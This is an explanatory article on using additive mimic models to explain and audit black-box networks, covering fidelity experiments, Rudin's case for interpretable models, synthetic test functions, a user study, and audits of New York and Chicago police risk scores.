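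| | Pneumonia | FICO | Magic | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimic, trees | 0.35 | 0.15 | 1.78 | 1.74 |
| Mimic, splines | 0.35 | 0.14 | 1.75 | 1.71 |
| Partial dependence | 0.47 | 0.16 | 3.17 | 3.85 |
| Averaged SHAP | 0.46 | 0.16 | 2.15 | 4.83 |
| Averaged gradients | 0.43 | 0.16 | 2.93 | 5.93 |

The mimics copy the network most closely on all four datasets, as expected, because only they are trained to minimise this error. Their advantage is tiny on FICO, but on Loan the other methods' errors are more than twice as large. On Pneumonia, averaged SHAP has the highest AUC but copies the network less closely than either mimic, which again shows that a more accurate model can be a less faithful copy.

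Except on Loan, the fidelity errors are in log-odds, which are easier to judge when converted to probabilities. If the pneumonia network gives a patient a 10% risk of death, a mimic that is off by 0.35 would put the risk at 7.3% or 13.6%. That is close enough to see which features matter, but a doctor deciding whether to admit the patient might care about the difference. On FICO, an error of 0.15 would turn a risk of 50% into about 54%. On Magic, an error of 1.78 would turn 50% into 86%, although some of this error may come from cases where the network is nearly certain and a large gap in log-odds barely changes the probability.

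The small networks were easier to copy on three of the four datasets. The tree mimic's error fell from 1.74 to 1.15 on Loan, from 1.78 to 1.12 on Magic and from 0.35 to 0.30 on Pneumonia. On FICO it rose from 0.15 to 0.21. Tan and colleagues suggest that the large FICO network is still simple enough to copy well because many of its curves are almost straight lines.

SHAP did poorly on Loan only when the researchers averaged its explanations into curves. The averaged curves had an RMSE of 5.10, while the separate explanations for each case had an RMSE of 1.99, close to the network's own 1.91. The researchers therefore recommend SHAP for explaining single predictions and mimics for describing a whole model.

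The gradient method failed badly on the small Magic network, with a fidelity error of 35.40 against 1.12 for the tree mimic. Although 99% of the network's slopes were between −5.6 and 6, 13 were below −1,000 and three were above 1,000. These extreme slopes produced absurd predictions for several cases. The method's AUC was still 84.52 because a few extreme scores hardly affect the ranking of thousands of cases.

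### Checking the curves against the network

A particular curve can still be wrong when average error is low. Tan and colleagues therefore made a known change to what a network could learn and checked whether the change appeared in the mimic. Medical experts had earlier divided measurements such as blood oxygen and respiration rate into ranges. The researchers trained a pneumonia network on these ranges, so it could not distinguish two patients in the same range. The mimic received the exact measurements and the network's outputs, but no information about the ranges.

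The mimic's curves for blood oxygen and respiration rate reproduced the experts' intervals. Mimics of a network trained on the exact measurements had different curves, although the patients were the same. This is good evidence that the curves describe the network and not just the patients. But the test is fairly easy to pass, because a jump at the edge of an interval depends on only one feature, so an additive model can represent it exactly.

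The FICO data provided a more practical test, because regulations govern the direction in which some features may affect a credit score. FICO ran a public competition with these data in 2018 and encouraged entrants to respect an expected direction for 16 features. The mimic's curves had the expected direction for 15 of them. The exception was the number of months since a borrower last opened an account, for which the predicted risk rose when it should have fallen as the number grew. The three other methods gave the same result.

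The researchers then checked the network directly by setting the feature to the same value in every record, recording the predictions, and repeating this across the feature's range. For 70% of the records, the prediction rose as the number of months increased. The reversal was therefore in the network as well as the mimic, though it did not hold for every borrower. The researchers did not establish its cause. The network also received the number of accounts opened in the past year, which overlaps with the time since the last account was opened, so the two effects may partly offset each other.

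This result is the paper's closest parallel to the asthma case. A readable copy of an accurate network showed an effect in the wrong direction, and a test on the network itself, which required query access, confirmed it.

Tan and colleagues also used mimics to follow a network during training. A network that trains for too long overfits, meaning it starts to fit accidents of its training data and gets worse on new cases. Developers usually stop before this happens. Tan and colleagues made a film showing the curves for five features of a medical dataset before, at and after the best stopping point. They expected the curves to become bumpier as the network overfitted. Instead, much of the overfitting appeared as excessive confidence, with log-odds further from zero than they should have been.

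For example, if a network's log-odds for a patient increase from 2 to 4, the predicted probability rises from 88% to 98%. Doubling every patient's log-odds would not change the AUC, but a mimic that copies log-odds would have taller curves. The film covers one network, so it can't show how common the effect is.

### Rudin's case for replacing the network

If an intelligible model predicts as well as a network, a hospital might as well use the intelligible model instead. This is Rudin's main recommendation for high-stakes decisions, and she considers it a myth that more accurate models must be less readable. She adds that someone who keeps the black box and explains it with a second model has two models to troubleshoot. She would rather people called such second models summaries or trends than explanations.

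Rudin also argues that being able to read a model can make it more accurate. She helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from records that included cable accounts from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Reading the models revealed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, and the most accurate models in the end were simple ones.

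Rudin has a general argument for why accurate models that people can read should often exist. She uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models whose accuracy on a dataset is within a small margin of the best. When the data are limited, this set can be large and varied, and if it is, it probably includes a model that people can read. The 2015 pneumonia results are consistent with this, because five quite different methods had AUCs within 0.015 of each other. Rudin offers the argument as a reason for optimism, not a proof, and warns that the readable model may be hard to find.

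The pneumonia mimic also supports Rudin. Its AUC is 82.24 and the network's is 82.18, which means that out of 10,000 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the mimic ranks about six more pairs correctly. This difference is negligible, so replacing the network with the mimic would not reduce ranking accuracy. The same is true on FICO, where the mimic's AUC is 79.42 and the network's is 79.37. Rudin reports that entrants in the FICO competition were told to build a black box and explain it afterwards, but that readable models predicted just as well. An additive model won one of the prizes.

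The two pneumonia models are equally accurate, but their predictions typically differ by 0.35 in log-odds, so they give some patients noticeably different risks. A hospital cannot use the AUC to decide which model to trust for these patients.

The results on Magic and Loan are less favourable to her. On Magic, the mimic ranks 9.25% of pairs wrongly and the network 5.94%. On Loan, the mimic's error is 23% larger than the network's. In the journal version, Tan and colleagues also tried more complex mimics. Adding joint terms for pairs of features reduced the error on Loan from 2.35 to 2.13, halving the gap to the network, but made no difference on Magic. A decision tree did slightly better on Magic, ranking 8.56% of pairs wrongly. But extra complexity can also make a mimic worse. On Pneumonia, the decision tree ranked 20.62% of pairs wrongly, compared with 17.94% for a simple linear mimic.

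These figures only partly test Rudin's claim. All the mimics learned from the network's outputs. An intelligible model trained on the real outcomes might do better, but neither version of the paper reports one for these four datasets. Rudin's claim is also about high-stakes decisions, and classifying telescope readings is not really one. Still, anyone who argues for replacing the network with an intelligible model would have to find one that closes the gap on Loan.

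### Reasons to keep explaining networks

Caruana largely agrees with Rudin, since he too would rather give a hospital an additive model that doctors can edit. The asthma case shows why editing matters as much as accuracy. The accurate additive model contained the same dangerous pattern as the rules, and it would have harmed the same patients if nobody had read it. Replacing a network therefore helps only if someone with medical knowledge reviews the new model. They could review the pneumonia model's 56 terms in an afternoon, but the model for return to hospital has nearly 4,000 features and would take much longer.

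On the Microsoft Research podcast, Caruana described how an organisation could keep a network for its predictions and use a mimic to understand it. This makes sense where the network is more accurate, as on Magic and Loan. It also makes sense for a network already in use, because a mimic can reveal a fault such as the reversed FICO feature before anyone has built and tested a replacement.

Caruana says additive models are no substitute for deep networks on raw images and sound. Rudin replies that researchers can still design such networks to be intelligible. She describes one that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph, such as the head or throat, with typical parts from its training images. It is about as accurate as the network it was based on. Its explanations come from the comparisons that determine its answer, so they don't rely on a separate model that could misdescribe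 how the network works.

Replacing a network with an interpretable model doesn't help when the network itself is the object of study. The training film shows something about how networks overfit that an additive model trained on the patients' outcomes could not have shown. It also doesn't help an outsider to replace a model when they want to understand a company's secret score, because the outsider cannot choose which model the company uses. Rudin suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

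Someone who can only copy the network must still decide how far to trust the copy, and here Tan and colleagues lend Rudin some support, even though they are on the other side of the debate. In the journal version, they cite research in which people deliberately built biased black boxes that produced innocent-looking explanations. They also accept that several different additive explanations can describe the same network when its features interact or are correlated.

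The evidence on accuracy is also ageing. The networks in these comparisons had at most two hidden layers, and the other methods date from 2018 or earlier. Researchers have since developed stronger networks for tabular data, including foundation models, which learn from many other tables before they are applied to the user's data. The pneumonia and FICO results do not show that an additive model would match the best such networks of 2025 or 2026. To find out, someone would have to train both kinds of model on the same patients and compare them on the same test cases. Rudin's second, weaker proposal would produce such comparisons routinely, because it would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

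## A test function whose true answer is known

Nobody knows the true curve for age or blood urea nitrogen in hospital records. If a mimic's curve looks strange, the cause could be the patients, the network or a poor fit by the mimic, and we can't tell which from the records alone. Tan and colleagues therefore also tested their mimics on a formula of their own, where they could compare every curve with the true one.

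### A sum of known curves

The formula adds up separate curves for eight features:

$$F_1 = 3x_1 + x_2^3 + 2\cos(\pi x_8) + x_8^4 + \max(0,x_7) + \sqrt{2|x_7|} + x_6\log|x_6| + \frac{1}{2+|x_5|} + e^{-2x_4^2} - \pi^{x_3}$$

The researchers drew 50,000 cases, sampling each feature independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. They added two features, $x_9$ and $x_{10}$, that have no effect on the result. Then they trained a large and a small network, the same sizes as those used for the pneumonia data. On test cases, the large network had an RMSE of 0.14 and the small one 0.48.

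An additive model can represent this formula exactly, because no term involves two features. When the researchers trained one directly on the formula's values, its RMSE was 0.02 and its curves almost matched the true ones. So if a mimic's curves differ from the true ones by much more than this, the difference must come from the network rather than the additive form.

The curves did differ. The large network's mimic followed the true curves but missed some detail, while the small network's mimic had only their rough shape. In the journal version, where the small network's RMSE is 0.46 instead of 0.48, Tan and colleagues report errors against the true values of 0.12 for the large network's mimic and 0.46 for the small network's. These are close to the networks' own errors and far above 0.02. The mimics therefore describe the networks, including their faults, and not just the data the networks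 were trained on.

The large network's mimic was slightly more accurate than the network itself (0.12 against 0.14). This is probably because a network combines all its features in every layer, so it tends to learn small interactions that the formula does not contain. An additive mimic cannot copy these interactions, which makes it more accurate but also means that it does not show this kind of fault in the network.

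The researchers then used the curves to predict where each network's error would be higher or lower. For the large network, they picked values where the mimic's curves departed from the true ones, such as 0 for $x_4$, $x_5$ and $x_7$ and 0.3 for $x_6$. On test cases with such values, the network's RMSE was 0.17, compared with 0.14 overall. For the small network, they picked values where the curves matched the true ones, and its RMSE fell from 0.48 to 0.42. Both changes are in the predicted direction but small, so the curves give only a rough idea of where a network will go wrong.

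The experiment also shows a risk in using a mimic to learn about the world. An additive model fitted to the original values would recover the formula much better than one fitted to either network's outputs. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar problem with simple copies of networks that predict numbers. Some copies matched their network closely but predicted the outcome less well than a linear model trained directly on the data.

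### One interaction, worked in full

Because $F_1$ has no interactions, it is an easy case for an additive mimic. It fails when there is one, as with the lift in the letting example, and a small formula shows exactly where the error comes from. Let $a$ and $b$ be yes/no features with values 1 and 0, and let the teacher compute

$$F = 2a + ab$$

Here $b$ adds 1 when $a$ is 1 and nothing when $a$ is 0. Suppose all four combinations of $a$ and $b$ are equally common. The average of $F$ is 2.5 when $a$ is 1 and 0 when $a$ is 0, so the best additive copy gives $a$ an effect of 2.5. The average is 1.5 when $b$ is 1 and 1 when $b$ is 0, so $b$ gets an effect of 0.5. A constant of −0.25 makes the copy's overall average match the teacher's, so the copy is $2.5a + 0.5b - 0.25$.

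| $a$ | $b$ | Teacher | Additive copy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.25 | +0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.75 | −0.25 |

No other additive copy has a smaller squared error. In the teacher, the effect of $b$ is larger by 1 when $a$ is 1 than when $a$ is 0, but in any additive model it is the same in both cases. The four errors together must account for this difference of 1, and the sum of their squares is smallest when each error accounts for a quarter of it.

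This is a good copy by the usual measures, accounting for 96% of the variance in the teacher's outputs. But it gives $b$ an effect of 0.5, which is wrong in every case because $b$ always adds either 0 or 1.

A joint term for $a$ and $b$ removes the error, but it does not settle how much credit $b$ deserves. The same teacher has at least two exact descriptions:

$$2a + ab \;=\; 2.5a + 0.5b - 0.25 + (a-0.5)(b-0.5)$$

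The left side has no separate curve for $b$, while the right side has one that rises by 0.5. A program that fits curves and joint terms could return either form. Tan and colleagues cite a study of medical records by Lengerich and colleagues in which moving effects from the joint terms into the separate curves significantly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen.

### Interactions in the test function

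To see how a larger mimic copes, Tan and colleagues added three interactions to their formula:

$$F_2 = F_1 + x_1x_2 + |x_3|^{2|x_4|} + \sec(x_3x_5x_6)$$

This function ranges from about −4.5 to 11.5 and is harder to learn. The large network's RMSE rose from 0.14 to 0.21, and the mimics differed from the network's outputs by 0.35.

The curve for $x_4$ shows how an additive mimic absorbs part of an interaction. Averaged over all values of $x_3$, the second new term equals $1/(2|x_4|+1)$, which is 1 when $x_4$ is 0 and one-third when $x_4$ is 1 or −1. The mimic's curve for $x_4$ therefore gained a sharp peak at 0. The curve for $x_8$, which is not part of any interaction, stayed correct.

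The curve for $x_2$ also stayed the same, although $x_2$ interacts with $x_1$. The product $x_1x_2$ averages zero at any value of $x_2$, so the curves can't capture any of it. Its typical size is one-third, which would account for nearly all of the mimics' error of 0.35. The curves therefore show no trace of the largest interaction in the function. Only the fidelity figure shows that something is missing, and it doesn't show which features are involved.

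### Bicycle rentals

The same thing happened with Bikeshare, a bicycle rental dataset with 17,000 records and 12 features, including the hour, season and temperature. The additive mimic's error in reproducing the large network's predictions (0.92) was more than twice the network's error in predicting the actual rentals (0.38).

The largest interaction that Tan and colleagues describe is between the hour and whether it is a working day. On working days, rentals peak from 7 to 9 a.m. and from 5 to 7 p.m. At weekends, few people rent bicycles at those times, and demand is highest from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. An additive mimic has only one curve for the hour, so it can raise or lower its predictions for a whole weekend day, but it has to put the peaks at the same hours as on a working day.

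Adding joint terms for pairs of features reduced the mimic's error on actual rentals from 0.98 to 0.60, closing almost two-thirds of the gap to the network's 0.38. An early version of the paper also reports fidelity, or how closely a mimic matches the network's outputs, for a different network trained on the same data. There, an additive mimic with pairs had an error of 0.58, while boosted trees, which can combine more features but are too complex to read directly, had an error of 0.40. Interactions among three or more features probably explain some of the remaining difference, and Tan and colleagues found one among hour, working day and temperature.

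A full set of such terms soon becomes unreadable, since 12 features form 66 pairs and 220 triples. Researchers are still working on how to choose and display them. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses distillation to choose them. *SAILS* (2026) fits additive models to a black box's local effects, which are how its output responds to small changes in a feature. It then sorts each interaction into one of three types and draws a chart suited to that type. The method is less reliable when features are strongly correlated or when more than two interact.

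### Four ways to share out an interaction

Partial dependence, SHAP, gradients and distillation each have to handle a black box's interactions somehow. Tan and colleagues compare them with two extremes: a feature's main effect, which leaves out every interaction, and its total effect, which includes every interaction involving the feature. The total effects of $a$ and $b$ would both include $ab$, so adding them counts it twice. The teacher $F = 2a + ab$, with all four combinations of $a$ and $b$ equally common, shows how each method handles the interaction.

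- **Partial dependence** gives 1.5 with $b$ set to 1 and 1 with $b$ set to 0, so the curve for $b$ rises by 0.5.
- **SHAP** splits an interaction equally between the features involved. Take the case where both are 1. Before anyone knows either feature, the expected output is 1.25. Learning $b$ first raises it by 0.25, and learning $b$ after $a$ raises it by 0.5, so SHAP credits $b$ with the average, 0.375. Where $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, the credit is only 0.125.
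- **The gradient method** credits $a$ with 3 and $b$ with 1 where both features are 1, because those are the formula's slopes there. These add up to 4 although the output is 3, because both credits include the whole interaction.
- **Distillation** gives $b$ an effect of 0.5, as in the best additive copy above.

After averaging, the SHAP and gradient curves for $b$ also rise by 0.5. This agreement depends on the two features being independent. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that when all features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive summary of a model. This explains why partial dependence did as well as distillation on $F_1$, with errors of 0.12 and 0.46 for the two networks. On $F_2$, the curves from partial dependence, SHAP and distillation also had similar shapes, and SHAP's were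 closest to the total effects. Tan and colleagues consider all these ways of dividing an interaction among features valid and see no way to measure which is better.

The proof does not hold when features depend on one another. Selbæk and Hammer added up the curves from each method, without further fitting, and measured how well the sum reproduced the model on new cases. They used 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs. SHAP was slightly worse than partial dependence on independent features but did best on the real data, where features are dependent. In 48% of the real-data comparisons involving methods other than partial dependence, the score exceeded the maximum that would apply if the features were independent.

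Other tests against known answers are less encouraging. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* tested LIME, SHAP, partial dependence and other methods on thousands of synthetic tasks and several real ones. The results suggest that every method eventually gives some features the wrong importance, especially when features interact.

### Features that nearly always coincide

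Now suppose that $a$ and $b$ are almost the same feature. Out of 1,000 cases, 495 have both equal to 0, 495 have both equal to 1, and ten have one equal to 0 and the other equal to 1. The teacher is still $F = 2a + ab$, and its best additive copy depends on those ten cases.

| The ten mixed cases | Best additive copy | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| All have $a=1$, $b=0$ | $2a + b$ | 0 |
| All have $a=0$, $b=1$ | $3a$ | 0 |
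| Five of each | $2.5a + 0.5b - 0.005$ | 0.05 |

$b$ has an effect of 1, 0 or 0.5, depending on which mixed cases are in the file, and the fidelity is excellent every time. If the file had no mixed cases, $3a$, $3b$ and $1.5a + 1.5b$ would all be perfect copies.

A marginal plot, which averages the teacher's outputs over the cases with each value of a feature, does not help. With five mixed cases of each kind, it attributes 2.99 to $a$ and 2.95 to $b$, which together are almost double the real total. Partial dependence avoids this error by setting $b$ independently of $a$, but it then relies on the teacher's outputs for combinations that rarely occur in the data. A neural network trained on these 1,000 cases would have seen only ten cases like these, so its outputs for them might be unreliable.

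Tan and colleagues demonstrated the problem by adding 1.0 to the number of rentals in the target data wherever humidity was between 55 and 65, then training a new network. Humidity is only weakly correlated with the other features. The mimic's humidity curve correctly gained a bump in that range.

Tan and colleagues then doubled the rentals wherever the temperature was between 15 and 18. The data also include the "feeling" temperature, which has a correlation of 0.988 with the actual temperature. This time a bump appeared in the curves for both temperatures, although they had used only the actual temperature to choose which records to change. Either the network or the mimic could have split the effect between the two, and the curves cannot show which. They conclude that correlated features have to be studied together, which is difficult when there are many.

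Additive models trained directly on outcomes have the same weakness. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, generated data in which the outcome depends on three features, $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$, plus random noise. They made $X_5$ almost exactly equal to the square of another feature, $X_3$. A model with the correct three features had an RMSE of 0.528, and one with $X_3$ in place of $X_5$ had 0.539. Noise alone would give an RMSE of 0.5. The two models are almost equally accurate, but someone who saw only the second would conclude that $X_3$ directly affects the outcome and that $X_5$ is irrelevant.

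One remedy is to penalise correlation between a model's curves during training. Zhang and colleagues point out that with this penalty, if two features are identical, the model must pick one arbitrarily. They recommend showing experts several models that fit about equally well and letting them choose based on their knowledge of the subject.

Mimic models differ in one respect, because the teacher either responds to $X_3$ or does not. An investigator with query access can change $X_3$, hold $X_5$ fixed and see whether the output changes. The test cases will be unusual, so the result may not describe how the teacher treats ordinary cases, but it shows whether $X_3$ has any effect of its own. Someone with only audit data cannot run this test, and would do better to report the combined effect of the two features than to interpret either curve alone.

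Additive explanations can be more stable than this. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) compares curves from five fitting procedures on one dataset and finds that they agree. It infers that if two procedures produce different curves where data are plentiful, at least one has not finished converging, though it acknowledges that correlated features can undermine this inference. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes synergistic interactions, such as $ab$, where features together have an effect they lack separately, from redundant ones, such as the two temperatures, where features carry the same information. The paper argues that additive models can tell these easily confused cases apart and that researchers have made little use of this ability.

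### Can people read the curves?

Trees can represent interactions and additive curves can't, so Tan and colleagues tested whether trees explain the bicycle network better. The 50 participants were either doctoral students in science and engineering or graduates who had taken a machine learning course. Each person saw one of six explanations of the large network, all produced by distillation.

The main comparison was between an additive model and a tree with four levels of questions, both using the same five features. The researchers chose this tree because it was the largest that was readable on letter paper. A tree needed six levels and 64 leaves to match the full additive mimic's accuracy. Of the 50 participants, 24 took part in this comparison. Another 14 saw a smaller additive model or tree that used only the hour and the temperature, and the last 12 saw either a linear model with two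 features or a set of five overlapping rules.

The participants ranked the features by importance and described how demand varied with the hour. They also calculated how the prediction for 11 o'clock would change if the temperature rose from 15 to 20. Finally, they looked for an error in the data, which showed low demand in spring and high demand in winter.

| | Additive, 5 features | Tree, 4 levels | Additive, 2 features | Tree, 2 levels | Linear, 2 features | 5 rules |
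|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE on actual rentals | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% | 100% | 86% | 83% | 0% |
| Ranked all five correctly | 45% | 0% | – | – | – | 0% |
| Described the two daily peaks | 75% | 0% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Calculated the change correctly | 33% | 25% | 14% | 100% | 83% | 0% |
| Found the data error | 33% | 8% | – | – | – | 0% |
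| Average time (minutes) | 11.7 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 5.2 | 14.9 |

The two groups differed most clearly on the daily peaks. Three-quarters of the people with the five-feature additive model described them, and many mentioned commuting. Nobody with the larger tree described the peaks, and most of that group thought demand rose to a single high point in the afternoon and then fell. The additive model also took less time to read, on average, than the larger tree.

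The smallest explanations were better for exact calculation. Everyone with the two-level tree worked out the change in the prediction, but only a third of those with the five-feature additive model did, probably because they had to read two values off a curve and subtract them. The linear model was the quickest to use but left out the most, and all its readers said that demand simply increases with the hour.

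The groups were small, with about 12 people for each explanation in the main comparison, judging by the percentages. The "33% against 8%" for the data error therefore means four people against one, which could easily be chance. Nine against none for the daily peaks is much harder to explain by chance.

The study also tested how well people could read an explanation rather than how well they understood the network. No question asked what the network would predict on a particular day, and none of the six explanations was an additive model with joint terms. The participants who described morning and evening peaks had read the curve correctly, but the network had learned that those peaks occur only on working days, so someone who relied on the curve would wrongly expect a rush at 8 o'clock on a Saturday morning.

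## Two police risk scores whose ingredients were published

In almost every experiment so far, researchers could run the teacher on any case they chose, usually because they had trained it themselves. People outside a company or a police department often have only audit data, a file of past cases with scores and outcomes. They cannot change one entry in a record and see how the score changes, as Tan and colleagues did to confirm the reversed feature in the FICO network. *Distill-and-Compare* presents a method that needs only audit data. Tan and colleagues first tried it on two policing scores whose inputs were public, so they could check the results against what was known about how the scores were built.

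Other auditing methods remove or scramble one feature, such as race, and measure how the predictions change. This requires query access to the model or the ability to retrain it, and the auditor has to choose the suspect feature in advance. Tan and colleagues' method requires only the file and examines every feature in it.

### A mimic and an outcome model

The method has five steps.

1. If the score does not rise in a straight line with the actual risk, convert it to a scale on which it does.
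2. Train an additive mimic to reproduce the scores.
3. Train an outcome model, a second additive model with the same features and the same records, to predict what really happened.
4. For each feature, subtract the outcome model's curve from the mimic's.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on many random selections of the records, to see which gaps are larger than chance would produce.

The mimic minimises the average squared gap between its outputs and the scores, as before. The outcome model predicts a yes or no, such as whether a tenant paid late, so it minimises a different quantity. Let $o_i$ be 1 if the event happened in case $i$ and 0 if it did not, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gave it. The quantity is

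$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[o_i\ln p_i+(1-o_i)\ln(1-p_i)\Big]$$

When the event happens, a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes increase it the most.

Now write $h_j^S$ for the mimic's curve for feature $j$, $h_j^O$ for the outcome model's curve, and $D_j = h_j^S - h_j^O$ for the gap between them. Because each model is a sum, the total gap between the two models for any person is also a sum:

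$$\hat S(x)-\hat O(x)=(h_0^S-h_0^O)+D_1(x_1)+D_2(x_2)+\dots$$

The comparison needs an additive form so that each feature has its own share of the disagreement, which a reader can plot as a curve. Suppose a letting company scores tenants for the risk of late payment. If the mimic adds 0.5 to the log-odds for tenants under 25 and the outcome model adds 0.3, the score rates young tenants as riskier than the company's records justify.

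As the lift example showed, two decision trees have no matching parts to subtract. In *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, an earlier draft of the same work, Tan, Caruana and colleagues also rejected trees because they are unstable, and an auditor could mistake an accidental difference between two of them for bias. An auditor could subtract one linear model from another, but linear models have only one number per feature and would hide a gap that exists only at one end of a feature's range.

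A gap between the mimic's curve and the outcome model's curve for a feature can come from the score, but it can also come from a poor mimic or a poor outcome model. Giving both models the same form, records and features removes some of these other causes. If the two curves coincide for one feature, the mimic is probably copying the score properly, so a gap on another feature is more likely to come from the score.

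### Putting scores and outcomes on one scale

The first step, calibration, was necessary for Chicago's Strategic Subject List, a police score from 0 to 500 for a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. Tan and colleagues plotted the scores against the outcomes and found that the share of people involved in a shooting was nearly flat for scores below 350 and then rose sharply. They suggest this may be because the audit data differ from the developers' data, or because the developers stretched the part of the scale that mattered most to them.

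To undo either distortion, they fitted a curve that never decreases and used it to convert each score to the log-odds scale. They then trained the mimic on the converted scores and left the outcomes unchanged. The conversion might look like this, with invented rates.

| Score | Share involved in a shooting | Converted score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2% | −6.2 |
| 300 | 0.25% | −6.0 |
| 400 | 3% | −3.5 |
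| 500 | 30% | −0.8 |

The steps from 200 to 300 and from 300 to 400 are equal on the original scale. After conversion, the first step is 0.2 and the second is 2.5, which matches the difference in actual risk.

Conversion can also turn a simple sum into an interaction, which separate curves for each feature cannot reproduce exactly. Suppose two features each add 100 points before conversion. For someone who starts at 200, either feature alone adds 0.2 to the converted score, but adding the other then raises it by another 2.5.

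Calibration also hides any error that is the same for every case. If a company's rent estimates are all 300 too low, calibrating them against actual rents adds the 300 back before the comparison begins. The method can still find errors that vary with a feature.

In the earlier draft, Tan and colleagues had instead scaled each curve by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of spread. This gives every curve the same spread, so a weak effect looks as large as a strong one, whereas log-odds preserve the size of each effect.

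### Telling a gap from noise

Any two fitted models will differ a little. To estimate how much of a difference is noise, Tan and colleagues set aside 15% of the records for testing and split the rest at random, using 70% of all records for training and 15% for deciding when to stop training. They make $L$ of these random splits for each of $K$ test sets. Both models use the same splits, so a difference between them cannot come from different training records.

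For a given feature value, let $\bar h_k$ be the average contribution across the $L$ models in round $k$, and $\bar h$ the average across all $KL$ models. The estimated variance is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(h)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\bar h_k-\bar h\right)^2$$

and the 95% confidence interval for the gap is

$$\bar D\pm1.96\sqrt{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(h^S)+\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(h^O)-2\,\widehat{\mathrm{Cov}}(h^S,h^O)}$$

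The last term, the covariance, measures how much the two curves move together from round to round. They tend to move together because they come from the same records, which makes the gap steadier than it would be if they varied independently. For tenants under 25, the gap was 0.2. If the standard deviations are 0.05 for the mimic and 0.10 for the outcome model, and the covariance is 0.003, the interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36. This excludes zero, so the gap is probably real. Without the covariance term, the interval would run from −0.02 to 0.42, and the auditor could not rule out noise.

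Each interval applies to one value of a feature, such as age 50, not to the whole curve. If two models truly agreed at each of 60 ages, about three of the 95% intervals would still exclude zero by chance. Tan and colleagues' estimate tends to overstate the variance, which makes such false alarms rarer.

### A weapon score with weights 3, 1 and 1

Under New York's stop-and-frisk policy, police stopped people in the street and could pat them down. After each stop, the officer recorded the reasons on a form. In *Precinct or Prejudice*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) studied about 760,000 stops on suspicion of carrying a weapon and proposed a simple score to help officers stop fewer people.

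They first fitted a model to 18 possible reasons for a stop, along with the precinct and the type of location. Five reasons had weights above zero, and three remained after the researchers rounded the weights to whole numbers.

| Reason for the stop | Fitted weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| An object that looked suspicious | 2.6 | 3 |
| Signs of a crime that the officer saw or heard | 0.8 | 1 |
| A suspicious bulge in the clothing | 0.6 | 1 |
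| An investigation already under way | 0.1 | 0 |
| A report from a witness | 0.1 | 0 |

An officer would add up the points and make the stop only if the total reached the threshold for that area. Goel and colleagues estimated that this rule would have found half of the weapons with 8% of the stops. Their full model, with 7,705 features, needed 6%.

Tan and colleagues used the three weights, without the area thresholds, to score 126,457 stops from 2012. They then trained a mimic to predict those scores from 40 features. It recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other 37 features zero weight.

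This is a useful check because officers may record several related reasons for one stop, and a faulty program could spread the weight among them. But the score is an exact sum of three features in the file. Unless some features duplicate others, only one set of additive curves can reproduce such a score without error. A plain linear model also reproduced it perfectly.

This file shows whether someone carried a weapon only if police stopped that person. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Personalized Risk Assessments in the Criminal Justice System*, therefore intended such rules only as a second check on people whom officers would have stopped anyway. An outcome model trained on this file likewise describes the people whom police chose to stop, and may be wrong about everyone else.

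### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The Chicago score was a harder test because police used it and would not release the algorithm, which they called proprietary. The Illinois Institute of Technology developed the score, which covered both people likely to shoot someone and people likely to be shot. After a legal battle with the *Chicago Sun-Times*, the police released the data without names.

The city's description of the data, *Strategic Subject List*, states that the algorithm used eight attributes and that race and sex were not among them. The eight were:

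- age at the latest arrest
- the number of times the person had been the victim of a shooting
- the number of times the person had been the victim of an aggravated battery or assault
- arrests for violent offences
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- narcotics arrests
- gang affiliation
- the trend in the person's recent criminal activity

Tan and colleagues gave the mimic all 16 features in their file. It assigned weight to the eight the police had named and almost none to the other eight, which included race and sex. The mimic was built without information about which features the police had named, so the result supports both the method and the police's statement.

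The outcome model did give weight to the eight unused features. According to Tan and colleagues, this suggests that they contained information about the risk of a shooting that the developers could have used. There may be good reasons to leave such information out, especially race.

This also complicates the comparison for the eight features that the score did use. In the earlier draft, Tan and colleagues explain that the outcome model spreads its weight over all 16 features, which changes its curves for the eight it shares with the score. A gap on one of those eight is therefore not necessarily a fault in the score. They recommend training a second outcome model on only the features that the black box used, but their reported results come from the model with all 16.

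The next table shows how well different kinds of model copied the Chicago score, and how well the same kinds predicted shootings when trained on the outcomes.

| Kind of model | Error in copying the score (RMSE) | Accuracy on outcomes (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 17.4 | 0.95 |
| Additive | 17.2 | 0.95 |
| Additive with pairs | 16.5 | 0.95 |
| Random forest | 14.0 | 0.93 |

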